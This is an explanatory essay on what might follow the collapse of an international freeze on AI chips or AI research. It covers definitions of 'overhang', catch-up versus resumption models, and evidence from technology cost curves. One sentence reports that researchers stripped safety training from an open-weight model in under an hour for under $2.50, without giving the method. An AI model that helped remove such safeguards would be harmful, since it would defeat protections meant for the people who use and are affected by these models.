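# Overhang and Catch-Up After a Collapsed Freeze on Chips or AI Research

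## Freezes on chips and AI research, and how they could end

In the debate over advanced AI, a freeze is an enforced halt to progress in computer chips, AI algorithms, or both. Its advocates want dangerous AI to stay expensive and hard to build while researchers learn how to make it safe. So far freezes exist only as proposals, which differ a good deal in what they would stop. The proposals cover how to keep a freeze in place in much more detail than what would follow if one failed after five or fifteen years.

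### Compute, algorithms and the firms that make chips

Developers train an AI model by running a program that processes huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve its outputs. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write software, is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI, measured by the operations they can perform. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic calculations.

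The other main input is algorithms, meaning the design of the model, the training procedure, and the ways developers select and prepare data. A better algorithm reaches the same capability with fewer operations, so the two inputs roughly multiply. A developer with twice as many chips and methods twice as efficient can train as if it had four times the chips. If only one input is halted, the other can still raise capability.

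*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few firms make advanced chips. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. In 2025 most AI chips were made on versions of TSMC's "5 nanometre" node, a generation of manufacturing technology that probably only two or three plants could run. Those plants need lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. Two or three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. China has its own supply chain, but it is weaker.

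NVIDIA dominates AI chip design less than it did. Broadcom supplies Google's in-house AI chip, the TPU, and Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equals that of two million H100s, the NVIDIA chip used as the field's standard of comparison. Chips like these cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to the *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the group's count in *The Epoch Brief*: 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

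### How fast each input grows

Epoch AI publishes two growth rates for compute. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of computing power has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Much of the gap arises because the longer period includes a surge in chip sales in 2023. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock grew 2.6-fold over the most recent year, close to the rate for new sales. Capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in the same year, because newer chips handle that work better than a raw count of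 operations suggests.

Higher spending accounts for much of this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Multiplying that by 2.5 for chips gives a seven- or eightfold yearly increase in the effective supply of compute. This figure is crude, and the algorithmic estimate is probably outdated and too low.

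The reason for thinking so is that AI systems now do part of the research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and have shortened their own forecasts because of them. Outsiders cannot check the estimate well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

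METR also tracks the capabilities these inputs produce. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023. By then its test set held relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Time horizon and compute are different quantities, so subtracting one growth rate from the other would not be meaningful. But the pace of improvement is relevant to what a freeze would interrupt and what might resume after one.

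### Why some people want a freeze

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task. They hold that nobody knows how to align such a system, or make it reliably pursue what people want, and that building one with anything like current methods could kill everyone. If they are right, the falling cost of AI is dangerous, because each year more companies, governments and eventually private groups can afford to build something that nobody should build yet.

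The limits in their proposal illustrate the speed. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and about a week to perform 10²². If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the gains would compound to a factor of 100 in a little over four years, and the same sixteen chips could do in a week what used to take them two years. A regulator who monitored only large data centres would miss clusters this small. If the trend continued for long enough, consumer computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those or should want to.

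Progress also sometimes comes in jumps that averages don't show. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. A comparable discovery during a freeze might come with little warning. More efficient chips cause a related problem, because a data centre that uses them draws less power and is easier to hide.

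The price buyers pay for a given level of AI performance is also falling, and Epoch AI finds that it is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The price of using a model is not the cost of training a dangerous one, but both fall largely because of better chips and better methods, which a freeze would target.

### What people have proposed

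MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 is the most detailed plan. The United States and China would lead it, and nearly every other country would join. According to the draft, broad membership is essential because if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only six months.

The parties would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and on-site inspectors, and smaller ones would need neither. Existing models could stay in use, but each could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. The 10²⁴ limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

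The treaty would require every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s to move into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked every chip. The treaty's governing council could cap annual production, but would not be required to, so that no country could build up enough capacity to develop AI rapidly after leaving.

The MIRI plan's research rules make it a freeze in the full sense, because they would halt progress in both chips and algorithms, although factories would keep making chips of existing designs. The rules cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites, better designs for AI chips, and advances in how factories make them. Officials would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would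 remain unrestricted.

One of its premises now looks outdated. In August 2025, the paper concentrated on training because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. It warned that if AI could automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well, which is far more intrusive. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that this point is close or already past. Governments starting a freeze now would have to monitor what permitted models were doing on permitted chips.

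The draft sets no end date. Its authors speak of a pause lasting "potentially decades" and think one of around five years might help a lot but still be too short.

Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, proposes a full halt to the production and sale of new AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI work) for data centres that train models. The forum post is a draft for a newspaper article. It argues that careful work inside the leading companies can't protect anyone for long, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models by only three to eighteen months. Researchers have stripped the safety training from one of them in under an hour for less than $2.50. Knaan Harpaz wants governments to act on leading-edge chip factories because they are harder to hide than data centres and harder to replicate than code and ideas, which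 spread freely. These factories cost upwards of $20 billion, take years to build and depend on ASML. Existing chips would keep running, and research on algorithms would continue. Knaan Harpaz concedes that the existing chips might already suffice for dangerous training runs, and that better algorithms could make the halt irrelevant.

AI companies have also moved towards restraint, though not towards a freeze. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower rate of improvement but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Among other measures, he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before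 using a much stronger new model to improve the next one.

Such a rule would have a modest effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For the 14-day version that Anthropic has agreed to try, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international deal such as the MIRI draft or Plan A, a rival scheme. Waiting periods don't restrict chip factories, so compute keeps doubling while companies wait.

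### Four ways a freeze can end

Governments might lift a freeze on purpose. Scher and colleagues would first want to see a field of alignment research with a years-long record of success, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build the next systems. Officials who lift a freeze this way decide how quickly to release chips and methods, and they can stop again if something looks wrong. Some worry that improvements would build up during a freeze and arrive all at once, but Knaan Harpaz argues that a moratorium that works through the supply chain can end in small steps. His argument holds if the people in charge of the moratorium are still in charge when it ends.

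In the other three cases they are not, and "breakdown" refers to all three. A country can withdraw openly. The MIRI draft would require it to give twelve months' notice and spend those months handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After that it would still face sanctions, sabotage or even military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that leaves because it wants superintelligence has little reason to comply with these terms, so a country that withdraws openly would probably keep its chips. Similarly, North Korea signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it, and now has nuclear weapons.

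A country or company can also remain in a freeze and cheat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and pessimistic about those with fewer than 100. Secret research is even harder to detect, because a few people with ordinary computers might make progress on a new approach. Cheating is already a problem for export controls. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

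A freeze can erode slowly without anyone deciding to end it. Inspectors miss more, exemptions widen, and budgets shrink as the original fear fades. A limit can also become less effective even if everyone obeys it. If methods improve a little each year despite a research ban, a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP permits a more capable model each year, unless officials keep lowering the limit against the wishes of those who want to use the compute.

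One of these routes can lead to another, since secret cheating, or just the fear of it, can lead to open withdrawal. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who suspect a rival has a secret project may have to weigh the risk from that project against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Two answers to what happens next

Suppose a freeze on chips, AI research or both holds for years and then breaks down. How soon would AI become as capable as it would have been without the freeze?

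AI progress could catch up very soon after a freeze collapses. Demand will have built up, related sciences will have advanced, and any existing but idle chips or methods will form an overhang, a store of capability that can be put to use quickly. Companies and governments that fear falling behind could then make up the lost years in a fraction of the time. In the worst case, people would have less warning than they would have had without a freeze, because a decade's worth of change would arrive in a year or two.

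The opposite answer is that progress restarts from roughly where it stopped, at something like the old speed, because new chips and methods still have to be developed. It may even restart from further back, since during the freeze factories close or turn to other products, experienced engineers retire, and research teams scatter, taking with them skills that were never fully written down. On this view, a ten-year freeze gains about ten years, even if it ends badly.

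## What counts as an overhang

An overhang is capability that actors could reach quickly if a restriction ended, because the inputs already exist. If a treaty keeps a warehouse of AI chips out of frontier training (the training of the most capable models), those chips create an overhang. A chip that was never invented because of the treaty does not, even if engineers would certainly have invented it otherwise. Predictions that a freeze will end in a burst of progress often count both kinds of chip as overhang, partly because the meaning of "overhang" has changed over the years.

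### The original meaning

The term "hardware overhang" goes back at least to *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly an AI might improve itself. Processors at the time ran at about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, but nobody knew how to make processors think. Yudkowsky suspected that finding the right theory could produce a huge jump in AI capability, because the fast hardware already existed.

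Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, developed the idea into an argument about timing, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the obstacle to human-level AI, the first such system will run near the limit of what its builders can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies. If software is the obstacle, chips will keep improving past the level that human-level AI needs. When someone writes the program, there will be enough computing power to run many copies, or a much faster version, straight away. So an AI that arrives early should lead to fairly gradual growth, and one that arrives late to a sharp jump.

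Other writers kept this meaning. LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing Overhang*, which cites a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagined AIs spreading across cheap hardware until they outnumbered people. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, adds that the hardware need not be idle, as long as its owners can divert it to AI once the software exists.

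In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described content and algorithm overhangs as well as hardware overhang, in the chapter *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*. A content overhang is text and other knowledge that an AI could absorb once it could read well. An algorithm overhang consists of improvements that people had designed in advance, which Bostrom thought possible but perhaps less likely.

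One early objection appears in the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book. If extra hardware is cheap and helpful, developers should already be using a lot of it, and a lot of the text on the internet, by the time they reach human-level AI. Later practice has supported this objection, since developers of language models now train on vast amounts of that text and spend billions of dollars a quarter on compute.

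In this older sense, faster chip progress makes overhang worse. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's reasoning that more hardware progress means more overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and so less opportunity to respond. Sandberg suggested deliberately slowing Moore's law, the trend by which computing power per dollar doubled about every 18 months, but then asked, "And who would want to slow down Moore's law?" A freeze on chips was therefore originally a possible remedy for overhang.

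### How the pause debate changed it

When people began to argue in 2023 about pausing AI development, they still used the word "overhang", but now for chips that a rule would keep out of frontier AI. In the older scenario, chips were left out because nobody knew how to use them. Nora Belrose's essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that stopping temporarily and then removing all limits would increase the chance of a fast takeoff, a very rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable.

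Zach Stein-Perlman defined the new meaning in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023). An overhang exists to the extent that leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more compute for training. He proposed measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. For example, if a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and a company has enough chips to perform 10²⁷ FLOP within a few months, the overhang is three orders of magnitude.

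The reading group's objection doesn't apply to this definition, because developers could leave useful chips out of frontier training simply to obey the law. But the definition focuses on training AI rather than running it. One reader of Stein-Perlman's article replied that much of what people mean by overhang is inference, and guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics processors to train but could run on about eight. Both uses would matter after a freeze collapsed, because the chips that trained a larger model could then run a great many copies of it.

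People also applied the new meaning to policies it doesn't fit. Stein-Perlman calls it "far too strong" to say that slowing AI creates a compute overhang whatever the method, since raising the cost of compute, for example, does not. A freeze on chips keeps compute more expensive than it would otherwise have become, so an argument about a pause in training, during which chips keep improving, doesn't automatically apply to a chip freeze.

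### Unused stock and unrealised progress

Jeffrey Heninger describes a common worry about pausing AI in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023). In this scenario, governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years while hardware keeps improving, then lift the ban completely. Developers train on far more compute than before, and capabilities rise extremely fast until they are back on their old trend. Heninger is sceptical that this would happen. His description of the overhang is also ambiguous, in a way that recurs throughout the debate, because it compares what AI can do under the pause with what it could do if the pause "had never been enacted, or were completely lifted".

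Those are two different comparisons. Had the pause never happened, developers would have everything that people would have invented and built in those five years. Lifting it gives them only what people actually invented and built. The gap between AI under a freeze and AI on its old trend therefore has two parts:

gap to the old trend = overhang + unrealised progress

Unrealised progress means the chips or methods that would have existed without the freeze but do not. Suppose that, over some period without a freeze, the total computing power of chips would have grown 100-fold and AI methods would have become 100 times more efficient. The two roughly multiply, so effective compute would have grown 10,000-fold, or by four orders of magnitude. Now suppose governments halt AI research and large training runs but leave chips alone, and chips improve as fast as they would have anyway. When the halt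 breaks down, the additional chip capacity creates an overhang of two orders of magnitude. The better methods are unrealised progress, which researchers still have to find. If governments had instead frozen both inputs completely from the start, with no spare capacity to begin with, the overhang would be zero and all four orders of magnitude would be unrealised.

So a surplus of chips would not by itself put AI back on its old trend unless chips had accounted for all the earlier progress.

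People who say that years of suppressed progress "pile up" are usually adding together what was stockpiled and what was never done. Chips can pile up in a warehouse and research papers in an archive, but ten years of chip research that nobody did leave nothing to release. They only widen the gap between actual technology and the trend line. The catch-up and resumption models differ on whether engineers would close that gap faster than they would have made the same progress without the freeze. Even if they did, they would still have to do the work, and they would need factories and staff to do it.

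Hardly anyone makes this mistake about nuclear power. Heninger points out that American reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of nuclear power say that lighter regulation could cut construction costs by a factor of ten, back to their earlier level. They don't predict that costs would suddenly drop to the level they would have reached after several more decades of decline.

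### What accumulates under each kind of freeze

| | **Chips not frozen** | **Chips frozen** |
|---|---|---|
| **AI algorithms not frozen** | Little, since developers use new chips and methods as they arrive. | Methods that developers know but lack the compute to apply at full scale: an algorithmic overhang. |
| **AI algorithms frozen** | Chips that developers may not use for frontier AI: a compute overhang, if there is also a limit on training. | No new AI methods and no better chips. More chips of old designs, if factories may still make them. Progress in other fields. |

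The lower left cell includes a condition about training because a compute overhang forms only when the use of chips is limited. If governments banned research on algorithms but let companies train models of any size, the companies would train on each new batch of chips with the old methods. Capability would keep rising during the freeze, and few unused chips would remain when it ended.

When only chips are frozen, developers can apply many better methods immediately on the hardware they have, so part of the gain appears during the freeze. Only methods that need more compute than anyone can assemble remain unused.

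Chips are also unlikely to improve at the old rate while AI stands still. Heninger notes that AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for Google's TPUs, so a ban on AI progress would remove much of the reason to improve them. A reader commenting at AI Impacts objected that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some compute overhang after a pause in AI development, but not after a freeze that also covers chips.

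### More chips and better chips

"Chips frozen" can mean two things. Governments can ban better chips, so that factories keep making existing designs on existing process nodes, or they can ban additional chips, so that the total number stops growing. Bostrom made a similar distinction when he listed three ways to get more computing power: a project can buy existing machines, companies can build more factories, and engineers can improve the technology. Buying is quick, but the other two would normally take several years.

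A ban only on better chips would still let the stock grow substantially. Li found that the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.6-fold over the most recent year, so factories added about 60 per cent of today's total in that year. If they repeated that output every year, with no new factories and no better designs, the total would be about four times today's after five years, ignoring chips that wear out. At the recent rate of growth, it would be more than a hundred times today's. The ban would prevent most of the increase, but fourfold growth is still an overhang if developers may not use the extra chips for frontier training.

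The MIRI treaty would freeze progress in both chips and AI research, but a compute overhang would still grow each year unless the treaty's council capped chip production. An overhang would also exist from the start, because companies already own far more chips than a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP requires. By contrast, Knaan Harpaz's moratorium on new accelerators would prevent the stock of chips for AI training from growing.

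A government could also cap the number of chips while letting engineers improve them. Owners would then replace old chips with better ones, and total computing power would rise even though the number of chips did not. To keep computing power constant, a cap has to apply to the operations that all the chips together can perform.

### Progress in fields nobody froze

During a freeze on chips and AI algorithms, the rest of science and industry keeps running, and progress there can spill over into the frozen technology. This happened with the land speed record, Heninger's closest historical parallel. The Second World War stopped progress in the record in 1939, and little more followed until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they did not quite return to the earlier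 trend.

Several things could grow in the same way while both chips and algorithms were frozen:

- Materials scientists could find better insulators and conductors, and makers of optical instruments could produce better lenses, mirrors and lasers. Chipmakers would benefit from these only after working them into new machines and processes.
- Programmers could improve ordinary software, such as the tools that spread work across thousands of computers. Some of this would help on existing chips at once.
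- People would keep producing text, scientific data and recordings, which adds to what Bostrom called content overhang.
- Utilities could build power stations and grid connections. These would remove one obstacle to new data centres, but they would do little for chips that already have enough power.
- The world could become richer, and more eager for AI.

Software and data come closest to an overhang, since developers could use them within weeks or months on hardware they already had. Better materials and optics would mostly shorten the work still to do. Wealth is less straightforward. In the short term, a single project with twice the funding can buy twice as many computers, as Bostrom observed, but if every company tries to buy at once and factories can't yet deliver more, the buyers mainly bid up the price of the same chips. Money can redirect chips from other uses right away, but it can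 increase the total only as fast as factories can make them.

### Borderline cases

The definition depends on the word "quickly", which has no natural cut-off. The difficult cases range from things people could use within days to things that might take them decades to use.

A trained model that the authorities have locked away is the clearest overhang. Its developers have already completed the expensive training, and anyone who obtained the weights could run the model on a small fraction of the chips that trained it. Its release would therefore not depend on new factories or a new training run.

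An algorithm that researchers published before officials banned its use is also an overhang, provided there are enough chips to run it. Its value is harder to estimate. Stein-Perlman argues that a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, and that some algorithmic improvements help only at larger scales. After a long ban, hundreds of promising methods might never have been tried on a large model. Some would fail, and finding out which would take time and compute.

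Whether a finished but unmanufactured chip design counts as an overhang depends largely on whether a factory can make it. Bostrom guessed that chips customised for a particular AI system might give a one-off gain of one or two orders of magnitude, so a stored design could be valuable. If a working plant already runs the process node the design needs, it still has to make, test and package the chips, and someone has to install them. That is slower than switching on a warehouse of finished chips, but much faster than starting from nothing. It makes sense to call such a design an overhang, but not a compute overhang, because it adds no computing capacity until the plant delivers the chips. If the design needs a node that no plant can run, most of the progress has yet to be made.

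A physical effect that scientists understand but nobody has engineered into a product is not an overhang. Knowing that a new kind of transistor can work may save engineers years of searching, but they would still need to put billions of these transistors on one chip, with few defects and at a price buyers would pay. If known physics were enough, every technology that scientists believe possible would count as an overhang, including many that nobody will ever build.

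## Catching up with the old trend or resuming where progress stopped

Nobody knows how fast engineers and researchers would make up the progress missed during a freeze. Stein-Perlman's article for AI Impacts describes two simplified models. In the catch-up model, developers return to AI's underlying curve of progress once they are free to. In the resumption model, progress restarts at its old rate, so a pause delays AI by the pause's full length. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but doesn't know where.

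The answer also matters to a company that pauses alone. If the leading company can only resume where it stopped, it loses a month of its lead for each month it pauses, but it may keep its lead if it can return to its old trend.

### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose governments halt all progress in chips and AI algorithms for d years. On the day the freeze breaks down, AI is d years behind its old trend. Progress then runs at m times its normal speed. Each year, developers make m years' worth of progress while the trend line advances by one year, so the gap shrinks by m − 1 years. They are back on trend after

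d / (m − 1) years.

After a ten-year freeze, progress at triple the normal speed (m = 3) takes 10 / 2 = 5 years to catch up with the old trend. AI is then as capable as it would have been without the freeze, but fifteen years' worth of change has happened in five. Catching up takes twenty years at one and a half times normal speed, and one year at eleven times. In the resumption model, m = 1 and the gap never closes. The purest catch-up model puts no limit on m, so AI jumps to the trend at once.

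A freeze that has no effect on the long-run trend can still delay many individual capabilities by years. At triple speed, an advance that was due three years after the freeze began comes eight years late, and one due after nine years comes four years late.

An overhang shortens the catch-up. If stockpiled chips and methods are worth four of the ten lost years and developers can use them immediately, they start six years behind the old trend. At triple speed they catch up in three years, because the trend also advances three years in that time.

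Triple speed is a demanding assumption because AI's inputs grow exponentially. The total computing power of chips sold has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, so fitting three years of growth into one would require nearly sixteenfold growth every year for five years. The formula also assumes that normal speed is constant. If AI progress would have accelerated during the freeze, the lost decade would equal more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace, and catching up would take longer.

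### Practice and feedback

Stein-Perlman suggests thought experiments for choosing between the models. In one, someone in 2018 trains a model with as much compute as OpenAI later used for GPT-4. If that model would have been only slightly weaker than GPT-4, compute accounts for most of what AI can do, and a company that left a freeze with many more chips could leap ahead. If it would have been far weaker, the missing years of research matter more. Another thought experiment compares a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 2023 with an identical run a few years later. He also asks whether a company could carry out such a run quickly without wasting most of the compute.

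His main objection to the catch-up model is that large training runs go better after practice on smaller ones, though he can't say how much better. After a freeze, developers would have to either work up through the intermediate sizes, which would take time, or skip them and get a worse model for their money.

He also points to feedback loops. AI tools speed up research, revenue from AI products pays for larger training runs, visible progress attracts investors and talented researchers, and conversations with users supply data. A company that stops advancing gets less of all this, so Stein-Perlman considers a full catch-up even less realistic. He mentions one loop that slows progress, in which frightening new capabilities can lead governments or companies to hold AI back.

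The feedback argument has limits. Under MIRI's draft treaty, existing models could stay in use, so companies would still earn revenue from them and could use them in research as soon as the treaty collapsed. That could help progress restart at its earlier speed, but it gives no reason to expect faster progress, because those models were already helping when the freeze began.

Progress can be faster after a freeze than before it only if something that affects its speed improves during the freeze. Research restarts at the speed at which it stopped if that speed depends only on how capable AI already is, but faster if it also depends on things that keep growing during the freeze, such as national wealth, neighbouring sciences or, under some freezes, the supply of chips. The two models therefore differ in how much of AI progress comes from AI research itself and how much from the passage of time.

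### Progress by the calendar or by output

Economists and engineers have argued about a similar question for decades, using data on the cost of manufactured goods. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond extend Moore's law from computing to other products and write it as

p_t = p_0 · e^(μt),

where p_t is the cost of a product at time t, p_0 is its cost at the start, and μ is the rate of change, which is negative when the cost falls. Read literally, the formula makes cost depend on nothing except the date. A factory that closed for ten years would reopen with costs ten years lower on the curve, so waiting would be as good as working. Hardly anyone believes this about a closed factory, but the pure catch-up model assumes much the same about AI.

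Wright's law takes its name from Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft in 1936. In this law, cost depends on how much producers have made:

c = c0 · X^(−w).

Here c is the cost of one unit, X is the number of units made so far, c0 is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how quickly cost falls as X grows. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about a fifth.

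If costs fall according to a formula based on cumulative output, ten years without production bring no improvement at all. After the halt, the speed of progress depends on how quickly cumulative output doubles. Suppose it used to double every year. To make costs fall three times as fast as before, the industry would have to increase cumulative output eightfold each year. In its first year back, it would have to make seven times as many units as it had made in its entire history. Strong demand after a freeze could push output toward that level, but factory capacity would limit the increase. The formula also assumes that idle producers keep all their experience, but in practice they lose some of their skills.

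Under Wright's law, the effect of a chip freeze depends on exactly what it prohibits. The MIRI draft would let factories keep making existing designs, so manufacturers would keep gaining experience, and those designs could become cheaper even if no better ones appeared. The complete halt to AI chip production that Knaan Harpaz proposes would stop this learning too.

Ordinary industrial data can't easily show whether Wright's law or Moore's law is right, as Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) explain in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* If cumulative output grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm rises by a constant amount, r. Under Wright's law, the logarithm of cost then falls by w × r every year, which is the same steady decline that Moore's law predicts. In their tests on 51 products and technologies, the two laws' forecasts were about equally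 accurate, because in most cases cumulative output had grown smoothly. The forecasts differ only when production leaves its usual path, as it would in a freeze.

Lafond and colleagues consider Moore's law more convenient for forecasting business as usual. Wright's law can also predict the effect of a policy, but only if experience actually causes costs to fall. Causation may partly run the other way, since lower prices increase sales and therefore output. They also cite Funk and Magee, who found that technologies can improve a great deal with hardly any production. A production ban that left laboratories open would therefore not stop all progress in chips, which may be why MIRI's draft also restricts chip research.

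### Whether setbacks fade

Farmer and Lafond studied what happens after costs depart from their trend. They compared two statistical versions of Moore's law, using y_t for the logarithm of cost in year t. In the traditional version,

y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t,

cost equals the trend plus a temporary disturbance, e_t. A bad year has no effect on later ones, and cost returns to the line. The alternative is a random walk with drift:

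y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Each year's cost is the previous year's cost plus the usual change, μ, and a new disturbance, n_t. Because the next year's cost starts from this one, every disturbance has a permanent effect.

If a product's cost normally falls by 10 per cent a year and a freeze holds it constant for ten years, the cost ends up nearly three times as high as it would have been. In the traditional version, which is the catch-up model, this difference disappears as soon as the freeze ends. In the random walk, which is the resumption model, the cost starts falling by 10 per cent a year again but stays nearly three times as high as on the old trend, so the product remains ten years behind.

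Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on historical data for 53 technologies. They repeatedly made forecasts from a short stretch of the data and compared them with what happened in the following years. On average, the random walk's forecasts were more accurate than the traditional version's, especially over short periods. The random walk fitted the forecast errors well once they allowed yearly changes to be positively correlated, meaning that a disappointing year tends to be followed by another. If technologies usually caught up after setbacks, a disappointing year would tend to be followed by an unusually good one.

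This favours resumption but isn't decisive. Many of the data series had only 15 or 20 observations, too few to test directly whether disturbances are permanent. Ordinary ups and downs in cost are also a weak guide to the effects of a ten-year legal ban, because demand and related sciences can change far more in ten years than in one.

### Evidence from wartime factories

To separate the effect of experience from that of time, economists need a period in which output rose and fell sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed to fight, largely regardless of price. Orders surged, levelled off and then dropped, so cumulative output was no longer closely correlated with time.

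One example is an armoured car made by Ford. Production began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had fallen dramatically by the following spring. The hours of work needed for each car fell more or less continuously, even after monthly output dropped. They seemed to depend on the total number of cars Ford had built, not on how many it was building at the time.

The economists assumed that cost falls both with cumulative output and with time, and estimated the two effects together in three sets of data:

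| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Fall for each doubling of cumulative output | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per unit: 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices paid by branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

The figures for each doubling follow from Lafond and colleagues' estimated coefficients. Aircraft, which were improving unusually quickly, dominate the labour data. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because the effect of experience on them disappears when each branch has its own time trend. The published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and time both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions".

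These shares suggest an outcome between the two models. Suppose production stops for ten years, no skills disappear, and the part of progress that depends on time continues as usual. If time accounts for half of normal progress, the industry restarts five years behind its old trend instead of ten. With the shares in the table, it would restart four to about seven years behind.

That probably overstates how much an industry gains by waiting. In the wartime study, "time" covers every improvement that didn't depend on experience with a particular product. Some of that improvement came from military research, which was growing very fast, and the economists had no monthly data on research for each product. A freeze on both chips and AI research would stop much of that work, leaving mainly progress in other fields. Also, wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while chipmakers advance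 largely by introducing new ones. The study is therefore more informative about the cost of making an existing chip than about the time needed to develop the next process node.

### A pause while compute keeps growing

The case for catch-up is much stronger when chips keep improving and only AI research stops. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model covers progress from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The speed of that progress depends on how capable AI already is, since better AI does better research, and on how much compute researchers have. During a pause, capability stands still but compute keeps growing.

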